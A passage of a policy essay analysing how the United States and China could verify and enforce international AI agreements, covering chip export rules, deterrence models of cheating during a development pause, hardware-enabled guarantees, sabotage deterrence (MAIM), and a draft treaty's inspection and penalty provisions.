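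Beijing has a better argument in the legal history than in the timing. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department once advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules. The department now maintains that supplying chips for rental to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask how long an American promise about the use of inspection data would last.

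Beijing may also be reading too much strategy into the rule. Rush Doshi, a former White House official, attributes it to a scandal over the ties of Nvidia's former chief executive to a Chinese businesswoman. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary might have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China. Officials who hold back a rule to protect a relationship are hardly using it as leverage. In a 1986 review in International Organization, Joanne Gowa warned that Axelrod's advice to states neglects the politics inside each of them. A rule that grew out of a quarrel in Washington can look to Beijing like a deliberate refusal to cooperate.

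A restriction gives leverage only if the other side believes that complying would lift it. Saddam Hussein stopped believing this about sanctions. Washington has presented the rule as closing a loophole and does not appear to have offered to relax it in return for monitoring, so for now it is more a reason for distrust than a bargaining tool. That could change, because the rule already requires data centres to identify their customers. Washington could license the use of rented chips in a third country on condition that both governments can check the computing logs. China would never hold the chips, and Washington could cut off access if the logs stopped.

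### Steps that either side could stop

The two governments could work up to such a trade through smaller exchanges, each of which they could stop without great loss.

| Step | What each side gives | What it can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare methods | A general account of how it tests models | The account |
| 2. Test one public model | Its scores for the same open-weight model | Nothing secret |
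| 3. Record one site | Digital fingerprints of a commercial data centre's records | Very little, since the records stay at home |
| 4. Open a sample | A few of those records, checked in a sealed facility | Whatever the check reveals |
| 5. Trade chips for logs | American licences for rented chips; Chinese computing logs | Computing already used; logs already shown |

The early steps would be useful whatever the two governments intended. By the end of the third step, for example, officials would know how often records arrive late or damaged, and could set the grace period accordingly.

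Like the promises the two governments have already made, they would reveal much less about intentions. Clinton St. Quarterly observes that in 1963 neither superpower gave up anything that would have closed off its future options. If a government expects to gain 10 units by winning its rival's trust and then cheating, it will take any series of steps that sets it back by less than 10 units in total. Osgood wanted steps that were both safe and convincing, but steps that are safe for an honest state are usually also safe for one that plans to cheat.

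The third step is a partial exception, because fingerprints put almost no burden on an honest state but hinder a cheating one. A cheating state could still use a site without them, so fingerprints would be strong evidence of good intentions only if they covered nearly every large data centre in the country, which neither government would consider a small step.

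## What would deter cheating once an agreement is in force?

Two governments that have learned to exchange data may later accept real limits on their AI development. Each will then see chances to break the limits in secret. Whether it cheats depends on what it would gain before its rival found out and what it would lose afterwards.

### How fast must someone find out?

Suppose that a cheating state gains *g* in every period until its rival finds out, which takes *L* periods. The rival then responds, and the cheat loses *l* in every later period. The state values each period at only a fraction *b* of the one before. Adding up the gains and losses shows that compliance pays if:

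*g(1 − bᴸ) ≤ l × bᴸ*

If *g* is 3 and *l* is 2, *bᴸ* must be at least 0.6. A government with a *b* of 0.95 will comply if it expects its rival to discover cheating within nine periods. With a *b* of 0.8, it will comply only if it expects discovery within two periods.

In an AI race, *b* may be low because the race seems likely to end soon. A government that would otherwise have a *b* of 0.95 might see a 16% chance in each period that somebody builds a decisive system. Nobody could punish the government after that, so its *b* falls to about 0.8 (0.95 × 0.84). Sytsma and Moon find that verification deters less as AGI approaches, for a similar reason.

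A prize for winning makes cheating harder to deter. If a state that cheats undetected has a 16% chance per period of winning a prize worth 20, cheating brings it another 3.2 per period, and its rival must detect the cheating within one period instead of two to deter it. If the prize is worth 100, detection within one period is enough only if the penalty also rises from 2 to 4.75.

Deterrence also depends on whether a government expects to be punished for cheating. If a government with a *b* of 0.95 thinks there is only a 50% chance that anyone will punish it, the expected penalty falls from 2 to 1, and the time limit in the first example falls from nine periods to five.

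### Why a pause wears out

Gan applies this kind of reasoning to a pause in AI development. Two countries, one six months ahead of the other, stop making their AI more capable but continue their safety research. At each review of the agreement, they play a short game:

1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance.
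3. Each secretly decides whether to keep pausing or to advance.
4. If one advances alone, the monitors may discover this while the other still has time to respond. The other then chooses between restarting its own development and waiting.

In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country. Control of the technology is worth 4, which the two countries share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one advances and 40% if both race. After subtracting the costs of development, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. A successful breakout is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats and 0.6 to the other.

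A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if the monitors catch it in time. To deter cheating, the monitors need at least a 32% chance of catching it in time (0.7 ÷ 2.2). But neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. At Gan's prices, a country spending 1.5 gets monitors who take 18 months on average to discover a violation and have a 32% chance of discovering it within 6.9 months. The agreement can hold only while each country would have at least 6.9 months to respond to a breakout.

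A follower that breaks the pause later needs less time to catch up, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months at the start to less than 6.9 months in month 19. Monitors could still deter cheating in month 24, but after paying them each country would have a payoff of only 0.7, less than it would get from a race.

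Cooperation ends even sooner if governments are slow to restart AI development. It lasts only until month 14.8 if a country needs one month to restart, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. If both countries promised to do the same safety research, cooperation would last until month 25.5, because the pause would be safer and so more valuable. Secrecy at AI companies would also help, because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

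In this model, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. A government that insisted on an 80% chance of catching a breakout would have to pay 3.6 for monitoring at the start of the pause, more than twice what it gains from cooperating. Many governments would probably insist on a chance near 80%, since they can't be sure that their rival calculates the way the model assumes.

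Gan's main example also depends on a temporary lead being valuable. In the simulation, a follower that overtakes the frozen leader loses its source of ideas and slows down. The leader reaches the final milestone first even if it waits until the planned end of a three-year pause. If only that milestone matters, the follower gains little by breaking out. The national payoffs are invented, so the 19 months are an illustration and not a forecast. The firmer result is that an agreement needs faster monitoring as it ages, unless the countries slow the growth of compute.

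### Would a frightened government carry out its threat?

In Gan's game, the honest country punishes a cheat by restarting the race, which would hurt both of them. Restarting is worth 1 to the honest country and waiting is worth 0.6, so it restarts. But if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above about 53% instead of 40%, waiting would be better for the honest country. The cheat could work this out in advance, so the threat of a new race would not deter it.

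The same problem appears when Gan uses the much higher risks from the simulation, in which a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. For the first six months of the pause, no amount of monitoring deters cheating, because the leader would rather wait than restart. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the agreement works from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race has only a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is believable immediately, but cooperation is worth so little that neither country will pay for enough monitoring beyond the first few days.

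Governments that fear AI may want an agreement, but the same fear can make them unwilling to punish cheating by racing to build more powerful AI themselves. They need penalties that hurt the cheating state without adding to the danger. Even with such penalties, a government may hesitate if punishment would expose a spy or hurt its own exporters.

States could make penalties automatic, so that no one has to decide whether to punish a violation. Patell and Guest discuss automatic degradation, in which a state fits its own AI systems, weapons or financial infrastructure with a mechanism that locks or destroys them if the state breaks a commitment, such as a promise not to strike first. However, the state could build new AI systems without the mechanism. Building them would also have to trigger the penalty, so someone would still have to detect the construction.

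### Choosing a response

An agreement could include several penalties that are harsher than a complaint but stop short of war. The table compares them by how soon they would affect a state that cheated, whether anyone would use them, and how much harm a mistake would do.

| Response | When it takes effect | Why a government might hold back | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Within days, if the host cooperates | The accused may demand equal access | Some exposed secrets |
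| Suspending shared data or market access | Within weeks | Its own companies lose business | Mostly recoverable, but may provoke retaliation |
| Stopping chip sales | After months or years | Exporters lose sales | A stronger foreign chip industry |
| Locking chips already in use | Within minutes or days | Lawful users lose service | Disruption to hospitals, banks and others |
| Sabotage | Within hours or months | The target may retaliate | Damage to a lawful project, possible escalation |
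| Military force | Within hours | It may start a war | Deaths |

Closer inspection is the easiest response to threaten credibly, because it places little burden on the inspecting state and may clear the accused. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who work beside laboratory staff, question them and examine the hardware could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. But inspectors would be most effective at declared sites, and they can't stop a state that has decided to expel them.

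Suspending benefits hurts a state only if the benefits are worth keeping. If members of an agreement share only warnings, they have very little to withhold. If they also provide each other with chips, market access or safety research, each member can stop its contribution without anyone's permission. But the accused state will usually stop contributing too, including the monitoring data that might settle the dispute.

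A ban on new chip sales would come too late to stop a state from cheating with a training run on chips it already owns. The threat of a ban would do more to deter small states that plan to race for years than to deter China, which is building its own chips.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Penalties built into AI chips could take effect before ministers could meet. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a small security processor that would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-proof casing. Under one kind of agreement, the processor would only prove what the chip had done, and governments would decide how to respond. Under another, it would block forbidden work, such as training runs above a certain size, and the rules would change only if all or most member governments signed the update.

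The second kind sounds safer, but Aarne and Petrie think the first would probably be more stable. In their model, neither state wants to cheat if:

*W × (1 − p) × q < 1*

Here *W* is the value of winning a race, relative to a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. The chance that a race ends in catastrophe is *p*, and the chance that the first state to cheat wins is *q*. If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, states comply as long as *q* is below 74%. If *W* is 2 and *p* is still 10%, the limit on *q* falls to 56%.

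Chips that only report keep *q* low, because an honest state can abandon the limits as soon as it learns that its rival has done so. Chips that enforce the limits could raise *q*. If a cheating state found a way around the enforcement, the honest state's chips would still be restricted, and the cheat would have a longer head start.

Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe in their model, which makes cheating look less attractive than it may be. If the loser still got a payoff of 0.3, the 74% limit would fall to 68%. Their preference for chips that report doesn't depend on the exact figure.

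A compromise would be to require each chip to have an operating licence signed by a government. Licences would help if a state moved chips to a secret site and claimed it had lost them. A state that had really lost the chips wouldn't mind if their licences lapsed. But a government that can refuse a licence can also misuse that power against companies or countries it dislikes. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough. The United States and China could then always license their own chips, so the penalty would not apply to the two most important parties.

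Rivals would also need to trust the factory. Inspectors could take apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had rigged 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one, and with 5,000 the chance would be 99%. Random inspection is therefore good at detecting preparations for a large secret training run, but it is poor protection against the theft of a finished model, because a single rigged device might be enough for that.

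### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists think states will deter each other with or without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or the model, and later openly attack the cooling or power supply. After that, they could launch missiles at the data centre and, as a last step, threaten other targets.

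Hendrycks and colleagues consider the threat of sabotage the default situation between AI powers, because large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. They also doubt that states would keep to a treaty without the threat of force behind it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* also describes a regime based on the threat of sabotage as a possible default, and notes that the threat alone might persuade states to police themselves.

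The theory gives states another reason to accept inspections, because a rival that can't tell a dangerous project from an ordinary data centre may attack both. Suppose a data centre is worth 10 to its owner and there is a 30% chance that a rival will disable it. If inspections would cut that chance to 5%, they would reduce the owner's expected loss from 3 to 0.5, and the owner should accept them as long as the secrets they expose are worth less than 2.5. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could do the inspecting and report only whether the site was breaking the rules.

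The threat works only if data centres stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that states agree not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also want states to build data centres far from cities and to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which responses.

The quietest forms of sabotage make poor warnings. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which gives saboteurs cover. A state that blames its engineers for the failure won't learn that cheating brings punishment. A state may also mistake an accidental failure for an attack by its rival and strike back. *Against racing to AGI* emphasises the danger that someone in the chain of command will misunderstand a signal or never receive it. It also predicts that deterrence will be temporary, since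 better chips and algorithms will keep changing what a state needs to threaten.

The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* goes further and doubts that either power could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Tan explains why the nuclear comparison may fail even if the weapons exist. A nuclear first strike is worth the risk only if the prize exceeds:

*(I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π*

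Suppose the cost of attacking is 10, the chance of disarming the enemy is 50%, and the damage from its retaliation would be 100. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the prize exceeds 120. If the damage would be 1,000, the prize must exceed 1,020. The standoff is therefore safer when retaliation would be more destructive. In Tan's AI race, the winner dominates completely and the loser can't retaliate, so the first mover faces no similar deterrent.

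Tan's argument is strong against threats to punish a state after it has won, but weaker against MAIM, which relies on disabling the project earlier. In practice, MAIM depends on whether a rival would notice in time and be sure enough to act, and both depend on monitoring.

Despite its criticism, *Against racing to AGI* recognises that an unrestricted race also risks escalation, and that deterrence could buy time for safety research. A different approach would be to reduce the gain from cheating, *g* in the basic formula, which would weaken the incentive to cheat even if nobody detected it. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to slow AI down. But resilient data centres are the kind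 of protection that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to forgo, so a government would have to choose how far to pursue each plan.

### A draft treaty with almost every penalty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* combines most of these penalties in one text. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Because open-weight models are already in circulation, it would also ban further training of existing models if that training uses more than 10²³ operations. Members would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site. By the draft's estimate, 16 of these chips would take a week to reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, and two years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

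The draft also allows limits on yearly chip production, which would slow the process Gan describes. Better training methods would still make the thresholds less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these methods cut the number of operations needed to reach a given ability to a third each year. The draft would therefore also restrict research into such methods, but inspectors would find that research much harder to check than chips.

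The draft relies partly on whistleblowers to expose secret research. It would protect their families, require members to offer them asylum and cancel contracts that forbid them to speak. If each of 200 people on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be only 18%, and a government that planned to cheat would choose people it trusted.

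An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the executive council orders a challenge inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. A complaint could therefore lead to a visit in about a week, soon enough to interrupt a training run that takes months.

The serious weakness is that the United States and China, the council's first two members, must both approve each inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft does place inspectors from both countries at declared sites, and they must approve every monitored training run in writing. But challenge inspections are meant for undeclared sites, where the two powers have the most reason to suspect each other. Both countries would be safer if each could demand a fixed number of visits a year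 without the other's consent, as the nuclear treaties allowed.

Without that right, a power that suspected cheating would have few options between asking questions and acting alone. It could impose its own sanctions. The draft also lets any member with credible evidence take "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression. The council would review the action afterwards, but a council member that had carried it out could veto the verdict.

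Scher and colleagues make this threat explicit because they think a clear threat deters better and is easier to limit. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes on Iraq in 1998 and on Iran in June 2025. Unlike Iraq and Iran, China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and either would probably retaliate if foreign missiles hit its data centres, even if it had signed a promise not to.

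The threat could also discourage honest declarations. Members would have to register the location, type and number of chips in each large cluster, and the technical body would pass everything it received to Washington and Beijing. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that a few known sites would be easier to disable. The host would see the register as a target list, and in Coe and Vaynman's model this kind of exposure makes honest states refuse inspections.

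Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A state that wanted to race would be very unlikely to do that. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions. They therefore mention stronger options, such as letting American and Chinese officials install switches that could permanently shut down each other's clusters. The switches would act quickly, and using one would be much less dangerous than bombing a cluster. But each government would have to trust its rival not to use them in a dispute about something else, such as Taiwan.

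### Who decides that a state has cheated?

Fast penalties are dangerous if the evidence is poor. Suppose monitors catch 90% of violations and raise a false alarm in 5% of honest quarters. If a state cheats in one quarter out of 50, only 27% of the alarms will be right. If a second, independent check of the same quality also finds a problem, the chance that the state has cheated rises to 87%. A third raises it to 99%, but if all three checks must find a problem before a state is penalized, 27% of violations will go unpunished.

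More checks also take more time. If each takes one period, three would exceed the two-period limit in the first example, where *b* was 0.8. When the race seems close to its end, governments may have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late. Gan assumes every finding is true, but acknowledges that false findings could make cooperation harder.

Punishing innocent states also weakens deterrence, because a state that expects punishment either way has less reason to comply. Responses should therefore become more severe as the evidence gets stronger. A first alarm could lead to a closer inspection, which involves no accusation. A second could suspend some benefits, and only a confirmed violation would justify locking chips. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement can recover from a small violation if the cheat has gained little advantage. The cheat could accept more intrusive inspections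 for a while to rebuild trust. A secret data centre would be harder to forgive, because its discovery would make other states wonder how many more there were.

A modest penalty for refusing inspectors could take effect automatically, because it is much easier to establish whether a state admitted them within 24 hours than what its chips were doing last month. Honest states sometimes refuse too, so the penalty would have to be modest, and a state should be able to end it by answering the inspectors' question another way, under managed access.

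In harder cases, the accuser is a poor judge because it may want an excuse to leave the agreement or attack a competitor, and a council is no better if the accused can veto its decisions. A technical team from countries that both powers trust could establish the facts if it published its reasons and said how sure it was. Governments would still decide on serious penalties, since none would let foreign engineers commit it to a conflict, but they would at least have to explain themselves if they ignored the team's findings.

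The parties would also have to agree on a standard of proof before accusing anyone of cheating. Patell and Guest, writing about automatic locks on weapons, warn that each side has reason to argue for criteria it secretly knows how to fool. They expect narrow rules that simple mechanisms can apply, such as limits on where a system may operate, to be easier to agree on and harder to fool. For an AI agreement, this is a reason to prefer rules about the number and location of chips to rules about the purpose of a computing job. A state could still misuse chips it had declared correctly, but those judging compliance would have to guess its intentions in fewer cases.
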